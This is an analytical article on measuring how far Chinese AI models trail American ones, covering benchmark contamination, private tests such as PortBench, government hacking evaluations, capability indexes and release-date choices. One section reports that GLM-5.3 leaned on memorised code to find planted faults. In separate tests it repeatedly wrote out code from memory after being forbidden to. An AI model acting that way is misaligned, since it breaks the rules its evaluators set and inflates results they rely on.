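The study can't separate the effect of a benchmark being private from the effect of its subject, however, because none of its private benchmarks is a hidden version of a public one. Most of the public ones, such as MMLU and GPQA Diamond, are collections of exam questions. The private ones include research mathematics, abstract puzzles and long software tasks. A Chinese model could do worse on the private ones even if no public benchmark had leaked into its training data, because its developer had concentrated on exam questions. When the team sorted the benchmarks by subject, the lag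 was longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

Half of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and the study counts two versions of that test. It also counts two versions of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles whose owners have to send the questions to a company's servers to test a closed model. A leak from either benchmark would favour the closed models and lengthen the measured lag. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation there would also lengthen the lag.

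The public results have other weaknesses. Only three of the nine public benchmarks had a single independent tester run all the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-model score that counted towards the lag came from the model's developer. Many benchmarks also lack results for some important models, so the team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which measurements to keep, and overruled it only to include more. One reader pointed out that METR, the research organisation that runs the long software tasks, had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025.

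The lag on private benchmarks is about four months longer than on public ones. Secrecy probably accounts for less than the full four months, since the leaks and the hosting problems would both lengthen the private lag.

### A new exam every year

A yearly exam allows a closer comparison, because each paper has the same format as the last but new questions. Artificial Analysis tested 19 models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest with 30 problems a year. The seven Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their 2024 score, and the 12 Western models lost 10%. People, by contrast, did slightly better on the 2025 paper.

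The ceiling on scores doesn't explain this result either. Measured as odds of success, the Chinese models' scores fell by half on average and the Western models' by about a quarter.

But losses varied widely within each group. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2% of its score, about the same as OpenAI's o3, while GPT-4o lost 60%. If the two groups did not differ, a gap this large between their averages would appear by chance about one time in 11. Two other testers, using different and often weaker models, found smaller differences between the groups. The research group GAIR measured average losses of 19.4% for Chinese models and 15.6% for Western ones, and the testing company Vals AI measured 11.2% and 10.8%.

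The 2025 exam was also not new to every model, because its questions came out in February 2025 and only three of the 19 models were on the market by then. Of those three, DeepSeek-V3 lost 34% of its score, o1 lost 4% and GPT-4o lost 60%. Some of the 2025 problems closely resembled older ones that were already online. The exam results give some reason to think that Chinese models of that period relied more on familiar questions, but a comparison of three models can't establish it.

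### When the developer chooses the tests

A company can also make its model look better without contamination, by publishing results only from tests that favor the model. CAISI has repeatedly tested Chinese models on benchmarks it chose itself, which guards against this.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. CAISI reported a similar pattern in December for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5, and was slightly ahead on a set of competition maths problems. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

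Cybench is a public benchmark, so the widest gap in that comparison was on a test that Moonshot could have trained on. In 2025, the kind of task therefore seemed to matter more than whether the test was private. Chinese models did well at answering questions but worse at tasks that took many steps.

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro put more emphasis on keeping tests secret. CAISI judged that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The eight-month lag came from CAISI's own benchmarks. This contrast makes DeepSeek's claims seem stronger than they were, because the company had put its own model three to six months behind.

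The next table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's nine benchmarks. The last column shows Opus 4.6's odds of success divided by V4 Pro's, calculated from CAISI's rounded scores. A figure below 1 means V4 Pro did better.

| Benchmark | Access | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 63% | 46% | 2.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | private | 60% | 44% | 1.9 |
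| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 46% | 32% | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | public | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 91% | 90% | 1.1 |
| FrontierScience (expert science) | public | 72% | 74% | 0.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition maths) | public | 95% | 96% | 0.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | public | 94% | 96% | 0.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | public | 92% | 97% | 0.4 |

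V4 Pro did worst on the two tests that DeepSeek couldn't download, which is what you would expect if questions from the public tests had leaked into its training data. But it did almost as badly on the public hacking challenges, though CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the challenges.

The table also shows how much the choice of benchmarks can affect a comparison. A company could truthfully report that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on every test if it published only the last four rows, and a critic could make the gap look very wide by publishing only the first three. One of CAISI's own charts comes close to doing the latter, since it shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails. CAISI committed to the full set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which protects its eight-month estimate from this kind of selection but doesn't protect the chart.

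### GLM-5.2 on public and private code

Z.ai also published a flattering comparison, which placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI replied in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark it called uncontaminated.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on the public SWE-bench Verified (75.3% to 87.1%) and by 19 points on the private PortBench (41.7% to 60.7%). The smaller gap on the public test does not necessarily mean that it overstated GLM-5.2's relative ability. The SWE-bench scores are closer to the ceiling, so log odds give a fairer comparison than percentage points.

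The next table gives American leads over GLM-5.2 in log odds on the five benchmarks where scores are furthest from the ceiling. CAISI published the scores but not these leads, which are calculated from them. A lead of 0.7 means about twice the odds of success, and 1.6 means about five times.

| Benchmark | Access | Opus 4.8's lead | GPT-5.5's lead | Mythos Preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | public | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
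| SWE-bench Verified | public | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | public | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | public | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| PortBench | private | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Relative to Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 did no worse on the private programming test than on the public one. The ceiling accounts for the whole difference between 12 points and 19. But GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 0.3 on the public test to 1.6 on the private one. The ceiling can't explain that increase, and neither can chance, since the margin of error on the increase is about 0.6 either way.

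It would be easy to conclude from the GPT-5.5 column that GLM-5.2 had practised on SWE-bench. The trouble is that Opus 4.8 falls back against GPT-5.5 in the same way. Opus 4.8 was six points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 17 points behind it on PortBench. Comparing each model's PortBench score with its own SWE-bench score makes the pattern clearer:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Fall in log odds |
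|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 81.0% | 78.0% | 0.2 |
| Mythos Preview (US) | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (US) | 79% | 60% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 73.6% | 43.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (US) | 73% | 41% | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.8 (US) | 87.1% | 60.7% | 1.5 |

The two Chinese models' scores fall more than those of most of the American models, but an American model's score falls the most. If a large fall is a sign of contamination, Anthropic's model is at least as contaminated as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A large fall could also mean only that a model is better at repairing software than at rewriting it in another language, and that explanation could apply to GLM-5.2 as well.

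The second explanation is plausible because the tests are different. On SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs an existing program, which may take only a few lines, while on PortBench it rewrites a whole program in a new language. PortBench also gives partial credit for the share of hidden checks the new program passes, so its scores don't convert neatly into odds. CAISI's figures are good evidence that GLM-5.2 was well behind GPT-5.5 at rewriting programs, but much weaker evidence that Z.ai's SWE-bench score came from having the questions in the model's training data.

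### Hacking tests by several governments

Several governments have tested Chinese models' hacking skills, which makes hacking the best-covered subject outside the developers' own reports. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks of its own, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

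AISI also ran both models on a longer test, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that it later used for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2's result but understates how far V4 Pro trails on long attacks. AISI had fewer tests of this kind and gave them less weight.

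AISI estimated a lag of 4–7 months, close to the 4–6 months that the LessWrong study found on public benchmarks. This is some evidence against the idea that developers' own tests hide a much longer lag. AISI's estimate was down from 6–10 months for most of 2025, whereas the LessWrong study found that the lag was growing. These trends could both be right, because AISI tested only hacking.

When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, American models clearly led on both public and private tests. K3 scored 32% on the public ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not reach the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. On the simulated network, K3 averaged 17 steps to GLM-5.2's 11, but was well short of the strongest American models.

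K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times. K3's one success isn't visible in its average of 17 steps, but it matters to anyone defending a weakly protected network. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, closed much of the gap. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, about three times the odds of success. Z.ai published both results, but a headline based on only one would have given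 a very different picture of the gap.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of building cyberattacks, and outside testers confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found its ability to be more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, went further and likened it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. They work for Anthropic, which has little commercial reason to exaggerate a competitor's ability but may have a political one, since it wants tighter controls on China.

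The security company Irregular found a longer lag. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model, though it was behind the leading closed models. Irregular first saw similar progress in GPT-5.2, which was eight months older than GLM-5.3.

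### Remembering the code

Irregular also produced some of the most direct evidence of contamination in a Chinese model when it planted faults in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed without understanding why the new code is dangerous. Irregular reviewed a set of GLM-5.3's successful attempts and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of them, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

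In some attempts the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the successes were false. The rules of those tests didn't forbid using memory. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to write out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so.

Irregular's finding shows that writing new questions isn't always enough to prevent contamination. Irregular had planted the faults itself, so no developer could have trained on the answers, but the code around them was public and the model could recall it. The finding doesn't show that Chinese models use remembered code more, because Pogorelec gives no comparable percentage for an American model, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too.

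The same weakness could affect PortBench. CAISI keeps the tasks secret, but if any of them use well-known command-line tools, a model's training data may include versions of those tools in several programming languages. That would help any model that memorizes code well, and outsiders cannot tell which country's models it would help more.

### New tests on which Chinese models did well

Some 2026 results on new tests suggest that Chinese models do not owe their scores mainly to familiar questions. Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Briefcase, its test of office documents such as spreadsheets and presentations, in June 2026, the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so Z.ai can have had little or no time to train for it. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 came third with 1,266 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,587 and Opus 4.8 with 1,356.

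If these points work like chess ratings, Opus 4.8 would win about 63% of direct comparisons with GLM-5.2, and Fable 5 about 86%. GLM-5.2 was therefore close to one of the best American models but far behind the very best, which roughly matches its position on public tests.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, ranked second behind Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports this result and treats it as early independent evidence that the model's coding gains extend beyond Z.ai's own tests. This matters because Z.ai's headline claim was a 50% improvement on its in-house Code Bench, which, like PortBench, outsiders can't check.

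Researchers' continued use of a model is a looser check on its capability. AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* concluded that GLM-5.2 "stood up to the hype". But part of its appeal was its speed and simplicity, which a model can have without being as capable as its rivals.

Chinese models have also done worse against US models on other new tests. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had slightly better odds of success than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but less than half Opus 5's odds on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. The gap between US and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis' index also jumped after the company gave unpublished questions more weight. In both cases the questions became harder as well as less familiar.

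### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its duties include helping to advance American leadership in AI. When it published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". It would be reasonable to discount CAISI's findings because the secretary who oversees it makes statements like this.

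CAISI's published scores look fairer than the press release. They include several tests that Chinese models won, and in May 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Britain's AISI provides the best check, since it used its own short hacking tasks and matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had picked. The two institutes are partners, and Britain isn't neutral between the United States and China, but if CAISI's hacking scores had a serious American bias, the two institutes would probably have picked different models.

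PortBench is harder to defend because outsiders can't inspect its tasks. CAISI promised a detailed description in May, but its July report gave only a short one. The published margins of error suggest the test is small. GLM-5.2's margin of 4.5 points suggests about 120 tasks or fewer. The same calculation gives 284 tasks for CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285, so the method seems sound. A small test can still show that GPT-5.5 is well ahead of GLM-5.2 on this kind of work, but a few unusual programs could shift the smaller gaps.

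Private tests also make up a substantial part of CAISI's overall estimates. For V4 Pro, CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally. ARC-AGI-2 counted for about a fifth of the total because it was the only current test of abstract reasoning, and PortBench counted for about a tenth because it was one of two current software tests. Nearly a third of the result therefore came from two tests that DeepSeek couldn't download, one of which may have leaked to companies that run closed models. The GLM-5.2 report doesn't include an ARC-AGI-2 score, so PortBench is its only private test of ability.

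The test settings might also favour American models. CAISI gave every model the same basic software for using tools and the same fixed limit on tokens. That limit would hurt a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer, as Kimi K3 reportedly does. Switching off some of the American models' safeguards was fair, because the aim was to measure skill and GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks.

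CAISI tried to avoid handicapping the Chinese models. It ran them on rented servers with their developers' recommended settings, and checked its installation by reproducing the developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond. That rules out the faulty hosting that worried the LessWrong team, but not a disadvantage on long tasks, where the tool software matters much more than on multiple-choice questions. AISI thinks its own similar approach slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do.

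American developers also train on public data, and if this inflated both countries' scores equally, the gap between them would stay the same. To show that the inflation favours China, researchers would need a benchmark whose makers publish a random half of the tasks and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, differences in difficulty or subject could not explain a larger drop for Chinese models than for American ones on the private half. Neither CAISI nor the LessWrong team had such a benchmark.

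## Turning scores into months: combined indexes and release dates

Analysts convert benchmark scores into a lag in months in four steps. They combine several benchmarks into one number per model. They plot each country's best score to date over time. They decide when a Chinese model counts as having matched an American one, and then they subtract the American model's date from the Chinese model's. Every step involves a choice, and for Kimi K3, defensible choices give a lag of just over one month to about six.

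### Combining the benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years of release, and some within months, so no single test can cover the whole period since GPT-4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gets around this by linking tests through the models they have in common. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both scored on an easy test, and the middling one and a new one were both scored on a hard test. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so the old and new models can be placed on one scale. Arena uses much the same method to compare models that have never been matched head to head.

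The ECI and CAISI's scale both come from *item response theory*, the method from exam design that estimates ability and difficulty together. CAISI gives each question one number, its difficulty. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item and gives it two numbers. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how quickly scores rise with ability:

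expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.1 and the other 0.4. A model with an ability of 155 would score 62% on the first and 88% on the second.

The slope allows some tests to respond more strongly to ability than others. Between GPT-4o and o1, the odds of success rose far more on AIME 2024 than on MMLU. If tests differed only in difficulty, the odds would have risen by the same factor on both, so AIME needs a steeper slope than MMLU. CAISI gets some of the same flexibility by working question by question, since a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a gentler curve overall.

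CAISI and the ECI also weight their tests differently. CAISI sets the weights by hand, giving its five subject areas equal weight. The ECI's weights come mostly from a statistical fit, although people still choose which benchmarks to include. A benchmark affects a model's ECI score most when its difficulty is close to the model's level and its scores rise steeply with ability.

CAISI needs a result for each question, so it runs the tests itself. The ECI needs only benchmark scores, so it can cover many more models. But any flaws in those scores also affect the index, including any boost that open-weight models get from public tests.

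The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, not an estimate of ability. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up a quarter of the total. A ten-point gain on a test with a 10% weight adds one point to the index, whether the test is hard or nearly solved.

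scaling01 objects to this, partly because agentic tasks and coding made up 58% of the weight in July 2026, and prefers to call the index a measure of everyday usefulness. But fixed weights have an advantage. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and within one version of the index a new model doesn't change the scores of old ones. ECI scores do move as new results come in. Epoch AI's estimate for o3 was 144.2 in October 2025, 146.8 in December, 147.3 the following May and 147.1 in September.

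Artificial Analysis also has a second index, the Progress Index, which is based on item response theory. The company's *AI Trends* uses it to chart the United States and China over time, but the company still ranks current models by the weighted average. People who cite "the Artificial Analysis index" for a lag between the two countries may mean either index, and the two can give very different impressions of the same model.

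### What counts as a match

Chinese and American models almost never have exactly the same score, so an analyst needs a rule for when to count two scores as equal. In its comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI treats models within one ECI point as equal. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better. The time between those two days is the lag, and the average of these daily lags is seven months.

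The one-point tolerance can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI's longest lag, 14 months behind GPT-4, ended in May 2024 with DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. By September 2026 Epoch AI had revised the scores, and DeepSeek-V2 was 1.6 points short. On the revised scores, the first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B in June 2024, after 15 months, and the first to beat it was Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, after 18 months.

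Measuring the lag daily also makes it change abruptly. It grows by one day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it falls. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, while the next-longest leader, o1, lasted a little over three months. So when Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4, it also matched everything American companies had released up to the end of February 2024. On the revised scores, China's lag fell from 15 months to about three in a single day because American companies had taken about a year to surpass GPT-4.

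Epoch AI uses a more statistical rule to decide when an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one. It recalculates the index many times, each time with a different random sample of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably worse can therefore count as caught up. Under this rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would have been six months if the open model had needed the higher score.

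That edition's four-month figure is poor evidence that the gap has grown since October 2025, when Epoch AI reported three months. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch AI averaged it over score levels instead of days.

### What an error of three points is worth

Only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was new, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of software task that a model could complete.

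To convert points into months, an analyst needs to know how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, an error of three points either way becomes an error of about two and a half months. Models without reasoning had improved by only six points a year, so the same three-point error would have equaled six months.

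Kimi K3 shows how wide the resulting range is. Epoch AI scores it at 157.3, with a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line reached 157.3 around 10 February 2026, about five months before K3 came out. It reached the bottom of K3's range in early December and the top in mid-April, so K3's lag could be anywhere from three to seven months, before allowing for any error in the trend line.

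This calculation may exaggerate the uncertainty. If a benchmark overstates K3's ability, it may overstate the American models' ability too, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared error. Epoch AI's recalculations account for this by comparing both models on the same sample of results each time. Even so, a reported drop in the lag from six months to four after a single Chinese release is usually smaller than the error.

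### Kimi K3, from one month to six

In the days after K3's release, scaling01 calculated the model's lag in several ways. The table adds two later estimates, one from the Progress Index and one calculated from Epoch AI's own score.

| Index | What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | K3 with the American models just above and below it | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index | China's trend line with America's | 2.9 months |
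| Progress Index | K3 with the first closed model at its level | 3.1 months |
| ECI, preliminary score | K3 with the American models just above and below it | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, Epoch AI's score | K3 with America's trend line | 5.1 months |
| ECI, preliminary score | China's trend line with America's | 6.1 months |

The day after K3's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and K3 at 57. The American models closest to K3 in scaling01's calculation were Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both less than two months old. On the ECI, the closest were GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, from February and March. In both cases, the longer lag runs from the release of the last American model that K3 beat, and the shorter lag from the release of the first one it did not beat.

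Most of the difference between the two indexes probably comes from their tests. K3 was strong at coding and agentic work, which dominated the Intelligence Index. It was weak on FrontierMath's research-level maths problems, where it trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. Neither index is wrong about K3, but the Intelligence Index is more useful to a software company and the other index is more useful to a mathematician.

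The trend-line figures describe Chinese models in general more than K3, which scored above the Chinese trend on both indexes. scaling01 prefers them because a single release can't move them much, though they are also slow to reflect a real change in trend. If the July trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

The first result is more likely to come from Chinese companies catching up on the particular skills the Intelligence Index tests than from the index's ceiling of 100, which leaves the leader less room to improve. When scaling01 converted the scores into log odds, which removes the ceiling, Moonshot and Z.ai still improved faster at their peak than the American companies.

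Early estimates deserve particular caution. Before K3 had an ECI score, scaling01 predicted 158.3 from its Intelligence Index result, then calculated 155.5 from the first available benchmarks. Epoch AI later calculated 157.3. The two early estimates differ by 2.8 points, which corresponds to more than two months.

### Two indexes that agree

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is similar on CAISI's evaluation and on the ECI. CAISI matched the model with GPT-5 and put it about eight months behind. On the ECI it scored 149.2, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. The ECI uses a different set of tests, so CAISI's private benchmarks are unlikely to be the only reason for its eight-month estimate.

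However, the agreement depends on using the same matching rule. Under Epoch AI's one-point tolerance, V4 Pro counts as equal to GPT-5, so the lag is measured from the next American model to take the lead. That was GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, which makes the lag six and a half months. GPT-5 Pro scored only a twentieth of a point too high to fall within the tolerance. If it had fallen within it, V4 Pro would have counted as equal to GPT-5 Pro too, and the lag would have been five months.

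### When the index changes under the model

Artificial Analysis released at least nine versions of its Intelligence Index in 2026 because models outgrow the tests. VentureBeat reported that the change to version 4.0 in January lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. These revisions make scores from different months useless for measuring progress. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October and 47 in December. Comparing these scores directly would make Moonshot's models appear to be getting worse.

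Version 5.0 was released at the end of October. New or revised tests made up 65% of its weight, including FrontierCode 2.0, which asks for changes to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific tasks at a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis' version history confirms the change of tests. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the previous version to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. However, Willison's list at K3.1 Pro's launch had it second, and two days after 祁's article Huxiu gave twelfth place and the same 47 points to MiniMax-M4.

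The drop in rank and the 18-point gap can't be converted into months without knowing which older American model also scores 47 on the new version. If that model was released in September, K3.1 Pro is about as far behind as it looked before. If it was released in spring, the lag is much longer than the old index indicated.

The lag appears short on the Progress Index, which Raschka (2026) used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* because its scale stays the same over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. A model two months behind can still rank twelfth, because three large American companies can release many models in that time, including several versions of the same one.

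The Progress Index is less reliable for the best models because its estimates depend on the few tests that are still hard for them. Tests that every leading model passes do little to show which one is best. datamager, a blogger who applied item response theory to Artificial Analysis' data, recommends keeping at least three tests harder than the frontier and letting no test carry more than 40% of the measurement. At the time, only two were hard enough. If Chinese models are specifically weak at the newest and hardest kinds of task, a single scale for general ability may understate how far behind they are on those tasks.

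### Looking back and looking ahead

All these lags are backward-looking, measuring how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. People who ask how long a lead will last often want the forward-looking lag, which is the time until a Chinese model reaches the level of today's best American model.

The backward and forward lags are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed. Suppose the gap is six points, American models gain 15 points a year and Chinese models gain 12. The backward lag is six divided by 15, or about five months. The forward lag is six divided by 12, or six months. If Chinese progress slowed to six points a year, the forward lag would be a full year, while the backward lag measured today would still be about five months.

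Forward lags are forecasts, so they are less certain. scaling01 forecast the lag for Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. The model had no official ECI score, but Anthropic had published a result from its own version of the index, which converts to about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a range of late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. If Moonshot kept to its own, steeper trend, it would reach 161 on 23 December 2026.

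K3.1 Pro may have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner than forecast. It beat Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview on the ECI. K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, two months before the date projected for Moonshot and more than four months before the one projected for China as a whole. This comparison doesn't refute the forecast, because it mixes two indexes and K3 had done better on the Progress Index than on the ECI. But it is a reason not to give much weight to a forward lag based on one summer's trend.

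### Announced, released or already in use

The last step is to subtract the dates, and the result depends on whether they are announcement or release dates. OpenAI announced its o3 model 117 days before releasing it. Epoch AI includes both dates in its data and calculates lags from the release dates. The next table shows how much the choice of date changes the lags, using the September 2026 scores.

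| When a Chinese model matches o3 | Counting from o3's release | Counting from its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point: Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 6.7 months | 10.5 months |
| Higher score: Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 months | 13.2 months |

The longest lag in the table is about twice the shortest, although all the lags are between Moonshot's models and the same American model on the same index. Even the top row depends on when Epoch AI calculated the scores. In its December 2025 data, Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.7 points behind o3, too far to count as a match. By September 2026, Epoch AI had revised the gap to just under a point.

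The announcement shows that OpenAI already had a model of roughly this kind in December 2024. Provided that the model didn't improve much before its release, the announcement date is better for judging what the company's researchers could do, while the release date is better for judging what customers could do.

Chinese models have the same problem. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot launched it, and 64 days behind when the weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for 3 December. The model hadn't changed by then, but a month had passed, and Raschka was measuring how old its level of ability had become, as Epoch AI does with its daily lags.

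A company can also use a model long before announcing it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the model's documentation. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and the public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. If K3.1 Pro was the first Chinese model at that level, China reached it four and a half months after the public release, six and a half after the announcement, and almost eight after Anthropic's staff got access.

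The February date is the least certain of the three, because the staff may have had an earlier version than the one Anthropic later described. scaling01 used the April date because counting one American model from its first internal use and all the others from their release would make the lags inconsistent. Nobody outside the companies knows when most other models went into internal use.

### Models the public can't use

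If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the lag between public releases understates the gap. Adding the difference between the two delays corrects for this. Suppose a Chinese model comes out five months after the American model it matches, but the American company had held its model for three months and the Chinese company for one. The American company reached that level seven months before the Chinese one.

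Safety testing is one reason for such a difference. scaling01 thinks American companies test more thoroughly and that this could add about a month to the true lag. Staged release is another reason. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations nine weeks before the public could use Fable 5, so counting only public models makes the lag at that level nine weeks shorter. This doesn't affect the lag of a Chinese model that is still well below that level. K3's lag on the ECI was the same with or without Mythos Preview, because K3 was compared with models from February and March.

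On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause won't shorten the measured lag at first, because Fable 5.2 was already public and Chinese models still have to catch up with it. If OpenAI and Google also released nothing better, and a Chinese company matched Fable 5.2 in June 2027, the lag under Epoch AI's rule would drop from seven months to zero that day, even if all three American companies had far better unreleased models. As long as OpenAI or Google keeps releasing stronger models, Anthropic's pause will have a much smaller effect on the figures.

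scaling01 suspected that something like this had already happened in July 2026. On this view, K3 looked close to the frontier partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping back larger models while it was unclear what the US government would let them release. Fable 5.1 did come out about seven weeks after K3, so Anthropic may well have been using it, or something close to it, when people were debating whether China had caught up. But outsiders can't check when Anthropic finished training it.

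They can't check this for Chinese companies either, and those companies also hold models back. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026, before the 2 August release date that Epoch AI gives it, and Moonshot waited 11 or 12 days to publish the weights of each of its last two flagships. These known delays are short, but a Chinese company could also have a better model that it uses internally and hasn't mentioned. Raschka notes that laboratories on both sides may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Adding the American delays without subtracting the Chinese ones would overstate the lag.

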